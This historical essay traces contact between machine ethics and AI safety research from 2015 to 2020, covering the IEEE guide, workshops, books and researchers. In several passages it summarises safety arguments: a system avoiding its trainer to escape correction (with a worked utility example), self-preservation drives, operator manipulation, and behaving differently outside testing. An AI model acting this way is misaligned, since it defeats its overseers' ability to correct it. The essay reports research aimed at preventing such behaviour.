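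The first version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* came out on 13 December 2016 as a draft for public comment. More than a hundred volunteers had worked on it in eight committees, each with its own chapter. The chapters list "issues", give some background on each, and make "candidate recommendations", so called because none was final. Members contributed as individuals, not for their employers. They did not necessarily agree with everything in their committee's chapter, so being listed as a member does not imply endorsing all of it.

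The public sent in over two hundred pages of comments on the first draft. The IEEE released a second draft with five new sections in December 2017 and invited comments on that too. It published the third version in 2019 as the "First Edition".

| Version | People involved | Values chapter | AGI chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, December 2016 | Over 100 | 14 pages | 7 pages |
| Version 2, December 2017 | Several hundred | Under "Foundations" | Under "Future Technology Concerns" |
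| First Edition, 2019 | An open community of over 2,000 | 29 pages | None |

The last figure for the number of people comes from the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society and counts everyone in the initiative's community, most of whom probably didn't write any of the text.

### Who was on the two committees

In 2016 the values committee had 25 members. Its co-chairs were Francesca Rossi and AJung Moon, a co-founder of a think tank on robot ethics. The members included Wendell Wallach, John Sullins, Winfield and Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University who had become Rossi's co-chair by 2019. Many of the others were academics in robotics or AI.

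The AGI committee had only six members. Its co-chairs were Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer of MIRI, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, who had contributed to the institute's survey of research questions. The others were Bart Selman, Roman Yampolskiy, Paul Christiano, and Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute.

Bourgon was the only person on both committees. Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the first Puerto Rico conference, was also on the values committee, so AI safety had at least two representatives there. The AGI committee had no machine ethicists.

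Some of the people best placed to connect machine ethics and AI safety worked on other chapters and were not on the committee that dealt with the subject. Stuart Russell was on the autonomous weapons committee, which Mallah chaired. Shannon Vallor and Thomas Arnold, who both thought that learning people's preferences was not enough, were on the design methods committee. Between them, Russell, Vallor and Arnold supported the main positions in the Hastings Center dispute.

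Rossi and Mallah could easily have compared the two committees' drafts, since both were on the initiative's executive committee and Rossi was also a scientific adviser to Mallah's institute.

### Embedding a community's norms

The values committee doubted that anyone could yet build a machine with parts that corresponded directly to values. It considered norms more realistic to implement, because a norm is an instruction to act a certain way in a certain situation. A machine that followed a community's whole network of norms would reflect the community's values, even if nothing in its program represented them.

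The committee divided the work into three steps, the first of which was to identify the norms. It thought a universal set was unrealistic, since norms differ between communities and a hospital robot needs different ones from a driverless car. It wanted researchers to document the norms for each community and task.

These norms will sometimes conflict. The committee recommended following the priorities of the larger groups that the machine affects, even against the wishes of its designer or manufacturer, and writing down the reasons. This could leave minorities at a disadvantage. The committee separately called for special attention to vulnerable people, a term it used broadly enough to include a healthy factory worker next to a 400-pound robot.

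The second step is to build the norms into a machine. For this step, the committee described top-down and bottom-up approaches and cited Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* and the Andersons' collection *Machine Ethics*. It listed "machine ethics", "value alignment", "safe AI" and "friendly AI" as names for one emerging field, much as Wallach's biography for the Puerto Rico conference had done. But it recommended only more research, and the chapter did not explain how an engineer who had identified a hospital's norms could program them.

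The committee said more about the third step, evaluation. It argued that a machine's norms should be compatible with people's norms but need not be the same. People expect each other, but not machines, to show emotion in some situations. They may also expect a machine to destroy itself to prevent harm to a human, which they would not normally ask of a person. The committee wanted developers to test machines with members of the community before release, in places like Japan's special zones for robots, and to keep testing them afterwards. It also recommended a recorder like an aircraft's black box, so outsiders could find out why a machine had misbehaved.

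### Preparing for more capable systems

The AGI committee was less concerned with which norms a machine should follow than with whether its developers could control what it did. Its chapter opens with the possibility that AGI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The first problem it discusses is an objective that developers have specified wrongly or imprecisely, and it then adds Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments about self-preservation and the gathering of resources. The committee asked developers to put much more effort into safety as their systems improved, and gave them five research goals:

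1. Work on known safety problems, such as those in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and in the work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.
2. Make systems transparent enough for their operators to understand their reasoning.
3. Build secure environments for testing systems that might be dangerous.
4. Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile or unfamiliar inputs, or suddenly become more capable.
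5. Make systems corrigible, ideally to the point of helping their operators to shut them down or modify them.

The committee also warned that safety is hard to add later, and illustrated this with the programming language C. A program can record where a piece of text ends by storing its length at the start or by putting a marker at the end. C's designers chose the marker because it was elegant and saved memory. As a result, a carelessly written C program can copy a long text into a space meant for a short one and overwrite the memory next to it. Attackers still exploit this error decades later. The committee thought AI developers could make a similar mistake if they chose a method for its performance and only later discovered that they could not align the systems it produced.

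The committee therefore recommended making systems "safe by design". It did not count a system as safe by design if the system had strong reasons to manipulate its operators and only the developers' restrictions prevented it from doing so. It wanted developers to use such restrictions only as a backup.

The chapter also recommended that organisations set up review boards and decide in advance what would trigger a special review, such as a system performing far better than expected. It said that researchers should be able to report poor safety practices without retaliation, and that they should share safety research openly but weigh the risks before publishing other results.

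The committee recommended that systems accept modification by their operators, but also that good outcomes depend as little as possible on the operators' virtue. These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because a system that always accepts correction will also accept it from an operator with bad intentions. Giving the machine some moral judgment of its own might help, but it might also make the machine resist good operators. The values committee was a natural group to consult about this, but the AGI chapter does not mention that committee's work.

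### Joint work or parallel chapters

The first version's end notes show how separately the committees worked. The AGI committee cited 23 sources, none of them about how to build a machine that makes moral decisions. It cited Yampolskiy and Fox's 2013 paper, which had called such attempts misguided, only for its discussion of review boards. The values chapter's end notes cite nothing by an AI safety researcher and share no sources with the AGI committee's.

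Both committees recommended a "common good principle", but they meant different things by it. The values committee took its version from an ethics centre at Santa Clara University and suggested using it to settle disagreements about which values should come first. The AGI committee took its version from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where it means that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals.

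More seriously, the AGI chapter undermines part of the values chapter's method. The values committee relied heavily on testing machines before release, but the AGI committee warned that a system might behave differently after a large change of context, such as a move "from a small testing environment to a large world". A robot that reliably sacrifices itself for people in a Japanese test zone might not do so elsewhere, especially if it has become more capable and has a reason to preserve itself. The values committee might have replied that it was discussing care robots and cars, which people can watch and recall. Neither chapter contains this exchange, though it would have been useful.

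The two committees agreed mainly on transparency. Both asked for it, and Winfield's committee on general principles listed a MIRI article on transparency in safety-critical systems as recommended reading, but each committee made its own argument.

IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the second version predicted that the final one would "very likely" be organized by themes or principles instead of committees, which would have given the initiative a chance to combine this material. But the First Edition still had separate chapters on most of the old committees' subjects. Bourgon's place on both committees may have helped each group learn what the other was doing, but it had no visible effect on the text.

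### How the AGI chapter disappeared

The wording on AGI was already more cautious in the second version. In 2016 the AGI committee stated without qualification that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. The summary of the 2017 version attributed this claim to "some theories" and headed the passage "Safety and Beneficence of Alleged Artificial General Intelligence". The word "alleged" may not have been aimed at AI safety in particular, since the same summary refers to the "alleged potential" of machines for autonomy.

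In the acknowledgements to the First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the organisers said they had left out the committee's chapter and two others, on autonomous weapons and extended reality (which includes virtual reality), "for timing reasons". They thanked Bourgon and Mallah and said the chapter might be published once it had passed the IEEE's review. The committee apparently still existed shortly before the edition appeared, because Bourgon's biography in the Future of Life Institute (2019) conference booklet from that January describes him as its co-chair.

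Timing is a believable reason but perhaps not a complete one. The AGI committee had not started late, since it had produced a chapter for the first version, as the values committee had. The three subjects left out of the First Edition were all among the four that the second version had grouped under "Future Technology Concerns". The fourth, machines and emotions, was included. The organisers had also planned for committees to vote on every recommendation under the IEEE's consensus rules, which may well have taken longer for weapons and AGI than for less disputed subjects. There is no evidence that anyone rejected the AGI chapter outright.

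By 2019, the values chapter had doubled in length. The guide contained a long discussion of how to give machines a community's norms, but no chapter on how to stop a highly capable machine from resisting its operators.

### From a principle to a test

The initiative's standards projects are numbered from P7000, and the IEEE drops the "P", for "project", when it approves a standard. There were three projects at the end of 2016 and eleven a year later. None of the eleven has AGI in its title. P7007, on definitions for "ethically driven" robots, was the closest to machine ethics. P7009, on fail-safe design, was the closest to the AGI chapter, although the chapter's committee had wanted fail-safes only as a backup.

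P7001, on transparency, is a good example of how a principle can become something engineers can test. In the 2016 draft, a system is transparent if it is possible to discover how and why it made a particular decision. Nobody can test a product against a statement that broad, because people need different information. Winfield's committee therefore asked for standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency" and suggested a mechanism for each group:

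- The user of a care robot could press a "why-did-you-do-that button".
- A certification agency could see the algorithms and how the developers had checked them.
- An accident investigator could read a secure record of what the robot had sensed and of its internal state.

Winfield then led the group that wrote the standard, which the IEEE approved in 2021 as IEEE 7001. It defines levels of transparency, from 0 (none) to 5, for each of five groups of people. At level 1, for example, users get documentation that explains how the system works and what it will do in typical situations. At level 3 they can ask it to explain what it has just done, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in another situation. A hospital could require level 3 for patients, and an assessor could check this by asking a robot why it had just phoned the doctor.

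The test is clear because it doesn't cover whether the robot's behaviour was right. A robot that hid a patient's tablets in food could reach level 3 if it explained, when asked, that it had hidden them. The standard would help people discover what the robot had done, but they would have to decide whether it was wrong. Moor's implicit ethical agents could meet the standard as easily as a machine that reasons about ethics.

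At least eight of the eleven projects have become standards. The IEEE approved the standard on well-being in 2020 and those on transparency, ethical system design, employers' use of data and definitions for ethical robots in 2021. It approved the privacy standard in 2022 and those on algorithmic bias and fail-safe design in 2024. The standard on system design has spread furthest, because the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022. But the standards are voluntary and companies don't have to report following them, so the number approved is a poor guide to how much engineers use them.

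## Shared conferences and edited volumes, 2015–2020

Between 2015 and 2020, machine ethicists and AI safety researchers often spoke at the same academic events, sometimes in the same session. The main ones were a series of AAAI workshops, a large conference at New York University (NYU) in 2016, and the AIES conference, which began in 2018. The NYU conference led to a book in which a chapter by Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor criticising value alignment directly follows two chapters in favour of it. A seminar in Germany that included just one AI safety researcher led to a paper with authors from both fields.

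### The AAAI workshops

AAAI held its first workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015, the same month as the Puerto Rico conference. AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* lists fourteen papers. Judging by their titles, about six are on machine ethics, five are on AI safety, and three are on other subjects, such as teaching and the economy. The Andersons, MIRI and Bill Hibbard all had papers there.

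Participants disagreed about where in a machine's design to put its ethics. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield had designed a separate ethical layer that filters a robot's choices. In one of Winfield's experiments, a robot that normally avoids collisions detects a human heading for a hole. The filter removes every option that ends with the human in the hole, so the robot bumps into the human. The team used model checking, an automated search through everything a program can do, to prove that the filter worked as the programmer intended.

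According to the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), an account by one of the speakers, some participants doubted that a separate layer would work in more complex situations. Many preferred a single utility function covering ethics and everything else. MIRI's paper, "Corrigibility", dealt with a danger in that design. Imagine a system in training whose utility function gives its favourite action 10 and the action its trainer would impose 4. If the trainer has an even chance of stepping in, the two options are worth:

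stay where the trainer can intervene: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

avoid the trainer, at a cost of 1: 10 − 1 = 9

The system therefore avoids the trainer. An ethical layer could forbid this only if its programmer had thought of it. Model checking can prove that a layer applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are good enough. Both fields could have worked on this problem, which was identified at the workshop.

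The second workshop, in Phoenix on 13 February 2016, mixed the speakers more thoroughly. The tentative schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) has five sessions of talks:

| Session | Machine ethics, or close to it | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI and Ethics 1 | Benjamin Kuipers, Joanna Bryson | Jessica Taylor |
| AI and Ethics 2 | David Abel and colleagues | Roman Yampolskiy |
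| AI & Safety 1 | Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi | Max Tegmark, Richard Mallah, Kaj Sotala |
| AI & Safety 2 | None | Benja Fallenstein, Paul Christiano |
| AI & Safety 3 | Conitzer, on the panel | Stuart Russell |

Conitzer and Rossi probably spoke under "safety" because the afternoon mostly showcased the institute's 2015 grants. Conitzer also joined Russell on the closing panel, about the most promising research for keeping AI beneficial. Yampolskiy and Toby Walsh spoke in the same morning session, Yampolskiy on pathways to dangerous AI and Walsh on why the singularity may never happen. Abel's team proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions, the method Hibbard had accused machine ethicists of ignoring.

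That July, a workshop at IJCAI, the main international AI conference, again had speakers from both fields, including Rossi, Yampolskiy and MIRI's Nate Soares. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for it, and the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) says the money went on bursaries for people who could not otherwise have come. AAAI's third workshop followed in San Francisco in February 2017, and Walsh edited its papers, *AI, Ethics, and Society* (Walsh, 2017).

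### Vincent Müller's volume

The philosopher Vincent Müller ran a series of conferences on the philosophy and theory of AI, including meetings at Oxford in 2013 and Leeds in 2017. His edited volume *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mostly reprinted papers from a 2014 journal issue. Its contributors, including Steve Omohundro, Yampolskiy and Daniel Dewey, came largely from AI safety and related work on AGI.

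Machine ethics appeared in the book mainly as something to criticise, and none of the field's founders contributed a chapter. Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy and also spoke at Phoenix, wrote a chapter on its limitations. He accepted that machine ethics might make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but argued that it could not guarantee such behaviour, because ethics itself is unsettled, computers have limited time to calculate, and the world is complicated. He added that even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure that AI was good for society.

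### The Dagstuhl seminar

Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, held a seminar called "Engineering Moral Agents" from 29 May to 3 June 2016. Fisher and Winfield organised it with the philosopher Christian List and the computer scientist Marija Slavkovik. James Moor and the Andersons, who were absent from the Hastings Center workshops, attended. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Engineering Moral Agents* (2016) lists 26 participants, of whom only Yampolskiy was an AI risk researcher.

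The seminar began with tutorials and short talks on machine ethics and the relevant philosophy, because the participants came from different fields. They then split into two discussion groups. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, reports that one group discussed how to write a moral theory in a form a machine can use. It illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which Jones is lying in a television transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks from fallen equipment. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes.

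A utilitarian program would add up the effects on everyone. If it scored Jones's pain at −10,000 and each viewer's annoyance at −1, it would leave him there whenever more than 10,000 people were watching. Many people think the size of the audience should not matter.

List presented a format that can express both views by stating which properties of an action matter in a given situation and ranking sets of those properties. For a utilitarian, the only relevant property is the total effect on well-being. Someone who would rescue Jones regardless of the number of viewers could include "leaves a person in agony for the sake of entertainment" and rank every action with that property below every action without it.

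The group noticed that different theories can recommend the same actions for different reasons. It did not settle whether a machine needs the right reasons or only the right actions, a question also disputed at the Hastings workshops.

The seminar's main gap was machine learning, which its organisers called "severely under-represented". This limited what the participants could say about the learned approach to machine ethics and about most of the systems that worried safety researchers. The organisers wanted to hold a second seminar in 2018. Dagstuhl held a related one, on ethics and trust, in April 2019.

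Nine participants, including Yampolskiy, Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Winfield, turned their discussions into a paper, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017). It dealt with how engineers could build, check and explain a machine's ethical behaviour. Charisi and colleagues borrowed an example from Stuart Armstrong, a safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. In "Cake or Death", a machine does not know whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. Moral philosophers would find the question trivial, but a machine has no common sense unless someone supplies it. Charisi and colleagues therefore asked philosophers to work out the smallest set of moral judgments that a given kind of machine needs.

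The paper's last section is about people who deliberately build or use machines for unethical purposes, a subject close to Yampolskiy's talk in Phoenix. In 2013, Yampolskiy had called attempts to build moral agents misguided, so his name on a paper about engineering them is notable. But he was one of nine authors, and the paper is mostly machine ethics with some ideas from AI safety. In *Engineering Moral Agents*, Winfield (2016) wrote that the group left feeling "a little closer to engineering artificial morality".

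### The New York conference

NYU's conference on the ethics of AI, on 14 and 15 October 2016, had far more AI safety researchers. Nick Bostrom spoke in the opening session with Yann LeCun of Facebook and Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who studies how machines could make moral decisions. The speakers in that afternoon's session on building morality into machines included Rossi and the moral philosopher Peter Railton, but no safety researchers.

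People from both fields spoke the next morning in a three-hour session called "Artificial Intelligence and Human Values". The programme, NYU (2016), lists talks by Russell, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wallach and the philosopher Steve Petersen, and a joint talk by Meia Chita-Tegmark and Max Tegmark.

Wallach complained of "a concerted effort to discard the languages of ethics" in favour of value alignment. He compared this to how the word "self" replaced "soul" during the Enlightenment. He admitted that moral philosophers had failed in many ways and had never produced a clear procedure for making moral judgments, but he wanted people to consider what they would lose by giving up ethical terms.

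Yudkowsky argued that alignment would be hard even if people chose a suitable task for an AGI. Everyone might agree that a machine should cure a disease, and its builders might still be unable to make it do so without causing a disaster. Ethical language would help them choose the task and say what counts as a disaster, but it would not make the machine pursue the task or avoid the disaster. The two talks were therefore compatible, and each described a problem that the other left unsolved.

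Petersen tried to derive ethical behaviour from superintelligence itself, using some of Bostrom's own assumptions:

1. Nobody can program a complex final goal directly, so a superintelligence will have to learn what its goal is.
2. It must therefore reason about its final goals.
3. Software minds can copy themselves and swap memories, so there is no sharp line between one such mind's goals and another's.
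4. A superintelligence that sees this will tend to be impartial between its own goals and those of others.
5. Impartial reasoning about final goals is ethical reasoning, and a superintelligence would be very good at it.

The third and fourth steps are the weakest. The boundaries between programs blur when they share memories, but that gives a machine little reason to care about humans, who cannot share theirs. The second step also offers less support than it appears to, because a machine might reason about its goal only to find out what its designers meant, as a detective investigates a motive without adopting it. Petersen claimed only that an ethical superintelligence was more probable than Bostrom allowed.

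### Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*

S. Matthew Liao, an NYU philosopher who had spoken at the conference and chaired one of its sessions, edited the book that came out of it. Thirteen of the book's seventeen chapters have at least one author who spoke there. Four of the five talks in the session on human values led to chapters, which appear consecutively in the part on superintelligence.

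Russell's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is the first of the four. Russell argued, as he had at the Hastings workshops, that machines should learn people's preferences from behaviour because people are bad at stating their objectives. He claimed that this would work to the extent that behaviour reveals human values, a condition that became important two chapters later.

Massaguer Gómez pointed out in *Reseña de Liao, M. (ed.), 2020, Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Railton had reached a similar position from moral philosophy. Railton wanted machines to learn ethics from experience, much as children do, and thought that some uncertainty would stop them from pursuing a goal regardless of the consequences. His chapter is in a different part of the book, on building ethics into machines.

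The next chapter in the superintelligence part is by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. It is a version of the MIRI report that Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) had published as *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They posed two problems. One is how to give a system the right objective, and the other is how to prevent harm when the objective is slightly wrong. They divided these into eight research areas:

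1. Recognising when training examples do not settle how to treat a new case, and telling a person.
2. Imitating people reliably on complicated tasks.
3. Helping people to judge the actions of a system more capable than they are.
4. Pursuing goals in the outside world rather than in the system's own sensor readings.
5. Keeping to typical examples of what the user asked for.
6. Avoiding large side effects.
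7. Pursuing a goal without pushing it to an extreme.
8. Removing a system's reasons to resist being switched off or to gather resources.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that the first three areas concern systems that act on what their users want in the short term, and so have less autonomy.

Taylor had spoken in Phoenix about one approach to the seventh area. A "quantilizer" ranks the actions a person might take, then picks at random from, say, the best 10% instead of choosing the top one. If a person would take some disastrous action once in a million times, the quantilizer will take it at most ten times as often, or once in 100,000. A program that always chose the highest-ranked action might take it every time. Nobody has to identify the disastrous action in advance, but the protection is only as good as the human behaviour the machine starts from.

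None of the eight areas requires a machine to distinguish right from wrong. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system's behaviour to match the interests of its operators, who might want something immoral.

The next chapter is by Wallach and Vallor, who wrote it after both had taken part in the Hastings workshops. Its subtitle, "From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue", starts with value alignment, which was the end point in the title of Wallach's New York talk, "From Machine Ethics to Value Alignment".

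Wallach and Vallor first argued that the vocabulary of value alignment research is not ethical in itself. Researchers use terms like "utility function", "preference" and "optimizer" because they are convenient for computation, but a utility function can assign a high value to cruelty as easily as to kindness. Wallach and Vallor then returned to the objection Vallor had made in the Hastings report to learning values from behaviour. They wrote that observing behaviour might reveal preferences but "will not indicate what is right, good, just, or appropriate" (quoted by Symons, 2025, in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*).

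They concluded that people can be sure of the safety of human-level or superintelligent machines only if those machines have something like virtue or moral character. According to Massaguer Gómez, they also thought virtue would require a humanlike sense of the body and the physical world. Symons reads virtue as their alternative to value alignment, while Massaguer Gómez thinks they wanted to combine the two. In the chapter's abstract, they call virtue the better long-term goal for AI safety research, which leaves room for preference learning in the meantime.

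Their strongest argument is the one about observation. Symons makes a related point about Railton's moral learner. Somebody has to choose what a learning machine observes, and deciding that a racist forum is a bad source to learn from is already a moral judgment. A machine that only conforms to its community also cannot criticise it, and mature moral judgment usually requires that ability.

Their positive proposal is weaker. Symons finds it unclear how a machine learning model could embody the virtues. *Aligning to Virtues*, a later forum post in favour of the idea, admits that virtues give an AI system more leeway in its decisions, so it is harder to tell whether the training has worked. This is a serious drawback in a proposal meant to provide assurance. The second problem that Taylor and colleagues pose also applies to character, because a machine whose virtues came out slightly wrong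 would still need something to limit the damage.

Wallach and Vallor's chapter clearly criticises the approach that neighbouring chapters defend, but those chapters do not seem to answer it. Taylor and colleagues had written their report three months before the conference, and the abstract of the 2020 version is almost unchanged. Russell's abstract defends his method in general terms and does not mention virtue or machine ethics. Neither reviewer describes a reply to Wallach and Vallor from Russell or Taylor's team. Massaguer Gómez found that many of the book's chapters seemed disconnected from one another.

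Rossi's chapter, written with Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei and Brent Venable, belongs to machine ethics and is about representing preferences and ethical priorities in the same system. Symons lists it among the chapters that avoid moral philosophy, and quotes its statement that "we do not seek to make normative judgments about what should be done". On that point Rossi's team had more in common with the value alignment researchers than with Wallach and Vallor.

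### The AIES conference

In February 2018, AAAI and ACM held the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. The conference was annual and published its proceedings, so it could have become the shared venue that machine ethics and AI safety lacked.

The first programme chairs had good connections to both fields. The 2018 chairs were Rossi; Gary Marchant, who had co-chaired the Hastings workshops; Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER; and the economist Jason Furman. Conitzer and Vallor chaired the 2019 programme with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Walsh chaired the 2020 programme with Annette Markham, Julia Powles and Anne Washington, who mostly study the effects of digital technology on society.

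The first three years included papers on machine ethics, AI safety and fairness. The 2018 papers included Loreggia's work on preferences and ethical principles, and Daniel Kasenberg and colleagues' comparison of explicit norms with inverse reinforcement learning. Google researchers also presented a paper that year on training a model so that its predictions do not reveal a person's sex or race. In 2019 Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported on whether companies had fixed their face-analysis software after an audit exposed its errors on darker-skinned women. No paper at the 2015 workshop had bias or fairness in its title, so fairness was a new subject that could draw attention from the other two. These examples do not show how large each subject's share was.

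*Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (Cruz, 2019) was one of two papers from 2019 that connected machine ethics and AI safety. Cruz argued that fears about value alignment were overstated. He thought a machine would need a body to become generally intelligent, and that having one would teach it to coordinate, live with others and recognise shared resources. This resembles Wallach and Vallor's idea of embodiment but is much more optimistic, since they thought engineers would have to aim for virtue. An objection to Cruz's argument is that some humans do terrible things even though they have bodies and share these foundations.

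The other paper was by Gillian Hadfield and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had helped to develop the off-switch game. They compared a machine's objective to a contract. No contract covers every situation, but people can usually rely on one because law and custom fill the gaps. For example, a removal firm's contract need not forbid its workers to knock down a wall to get a sofa out. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell proposed research on machines that could fill gaps in the same way, which would require them to understand a community's norms as well as one person's preferences. This was close to what machine ethicists had asked for at the Hastings workshops.

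## Researchers who worked in both fields

Much of the contact between machine ethics and AI safety depended on seven people: Wendell Wallach, Shannon Vallor, Francesca Rossi, Vincent Conitzer, Stuart Russell, Roman Yampolskiy and Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes. Four of them wrote papers with someone from the other field, but only Conitzer is known to have done so more than once. Between 2018 and 2020, Baum and several others also published arguments for cooperation, but most of these dealt with a different divide, between people who worry about today's AI and those who worry about AI in the distant future.

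### Wallach and Vallor

Wallach introduced safety researchers to machine ethics and to older fields that study accidents, and he gave ethicists access to people who build AI. He told Kumar that philosophers and social scientists "tend to overplay the difficulties" and that computer scientists underplay them. He hoped the two groups would learn enough of each other's language to see the value of working together, and thought this was beginning to happen. He found volunteers for governance more easily. At the first Hastings workshop, he and Gary Marchant introduced a pilot project on international governance, and nearly everyone there agreed to work on it.

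Wallach was a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council from 2020 to 2024, according to Global Economic Summit's *Wendell Wallach*. He founded the council's AI and Equality Initiative and ran it with Anja Kaspersen, who had attended all three Hastings workshops. His main co-authors on AI (Allen, Marchant and Vallor) all come from outside AI safety.

Vallor brought virtue ethics to the debate about value alignment. She moved to the University of Edinburgh in 2020, and her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) argues that AI systems trained on records of human behaviour reflect people's past and cannot show them how to live better. This extends her objection at the workshops that behaviour doesn't reveal what is right. Vallor and Viktoriya Krakovna, a safety researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, are both co-authors of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report.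 It has more than fifty authors, so it is only weak evidence that the two worked closely together.

### Rossi, Conitzer and Russell

Rossi applied the methods she had used to study preferences to machine ethics, and she borrowed examples of misbehaving systems from AI safety. She also had a formal role in most of the efforts to connect the fields, including the Asilomar conference, the IEEE guide and AIES. But she wrote most of her machine ethics papers with philosophers, psychologists and other computer scientists.

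Rossi became IBM's global leader for AI ethics and was president of AAAI from 2022 to 2024. Some of her later research is about machines that switch between quick and careful reasoning, an idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had taken part in the Hastings workshops.

Of these researchers, Conitzer changed his interests the most. In 2016 he called human extinction by AI an unrealistic threat. *Social Choice for Moral AI* (Conitzer 2023), a set of lecture slides, records his move from Duke to Carnegie Mellon University, with a second post at Oxford. At Carnegie Mellon he runs a laboratory on cooperation between AI systems. The slides include an imaginary conversation in which one self-driving car threatens to tailgate another unless it moves aside. Each car may be serving its own passenger, so aligning each one with its user would not solve the problem. Conitzer wrote a paper on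 such questions in 2023 with Caspar Oesterheld, who had come from AI safety research.

The best example of a joint paper is *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). Its twelve authors include Russell as well as Rachel Freedman, who had led the kidney study at Duke before joining Russell's centre at Berkeley. The paper came out of a workshop on "Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety" in Berkeley in December 2023, almost eight years after Conitzer and Russell sat on the same panel in Phoenix. It describes the communities whose knowledge is needed for this work as "so far mostly disjoint".

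The meetings of 2015–2020 contributed to this paper, but other factors probably mattered more. Conitzer had been publishing on voting since 2002, and Freedman's move to Berkeley directly linked the two groups. The success of chatbots also gave them a new problem to work on, because AI companies were training these systems on the judgments of people who disagreed.

Russell brought inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game to the ethicists. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) explains his approach for general readers. He still works on AI safety at Berkeley and became president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in 2025. The association covers AI ethics in general, so machines that make moral judgments are only a small part of its subject.

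### Yampolskiy and Baum

Yampolskiy attended more machine ethics events than most safety researchers, although he had rejected the field's main aim in 2013. He co-wrote the paper that followed the Dagstuhl seminar. His 2018 collection on AI safety included chapters by Rossi's team and by Mahendra Prasad, who wrote about using voting theory for value alignment. He has since become more pessimistic, and argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that nobody has shown that people could control a superintelligence. If he is right, neither moral rules nor learned preferences would be enough to control one.

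Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank. He compared ideas from machine ethics and AI safety in a paper partly funded by a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute. In a sequel, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024), he warned that if machines follow society's values, people can influence the machines by changing society. The extreme methods listed in GCRI's summary include fertility policy and genocide.

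None of the seven is known to have renewed a grant for joint work. The table shows the other four signs of lasting collaboration.

| Researcher | Papers with the other field | Shared venue | Cites the other field | Joint institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallach | None known | Hastings workshops, until 2018 | Yes | None |
| Vallor | One, with over 50 authors | AIES | Yes | None |
| Rossi | None known | AIES | Yes | None |
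| Conitzer | At least two, in 2023 and 2024 | AIES, Berkeley workshop | Yes | None |
| Russell | One, in 2024 | Hastings workshops, until 2018 | A little | One, for AI ethics in general |
| Yampolskiy | One, in 2017 | Dagstuhl seminar | Yes, often critically | None |
| Baum | None known | None | Yes | None |

### Near-term and long-term AI

Baum first argued for cooperation in October 2016, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In the full version, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), he called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists".

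Some futurists want to build a machine with human-level intelligence. Others start from the principle that all lives count equally, including future ones. Future people may vastly outnumber those alive now, so these futurists consider even a small chance that AI could wipe out humanity more important than almost any present problem. Presentists prefer problems they can observe and test, and many AI researchers also fear that speculating would damage their reputations. Baum found it ironic that presentists oppose racial bias in today's algorithms because they believe people are equal, while the same belief leads some futurists to give the issue low priority.

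Seth Baum proposed replacing the division between "presentists", who focus on near-term AI, and "futurists", who focus on long-term AI, with one between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists could then work together on three things: persuading AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, doing technical research that applies to both weak and powerful systems, and increasing AI expertise in government. He suggested starting with near-term issues because they interest more people, and because researchers who learned to care about society now would probably still care once more powerful systems arrived.

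This would do little to connect machine ethics with AI safety. The paper mentions Ronald Arkin only as someone concerned with military robots and does not discuss his work on giving robots ethical constraints. Wallach and Russell were both already societalists but disagreed about how a machine should make decisions. Baum also looked for projects that required no sacrifice from either side, but people with limited money have to choose, as the Future of Life Institute did with its 2018 grants.

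Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both ran research centres in Cambridge, made a similar case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They too wrote about time horizons, and their examples of short-term problems were privacy and algorithmic bias. They argued that people concerned about the long term should take an interest in current policies and collaborations because these could affect what happens later. They said people working on short-term problems could, in turn, use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans.

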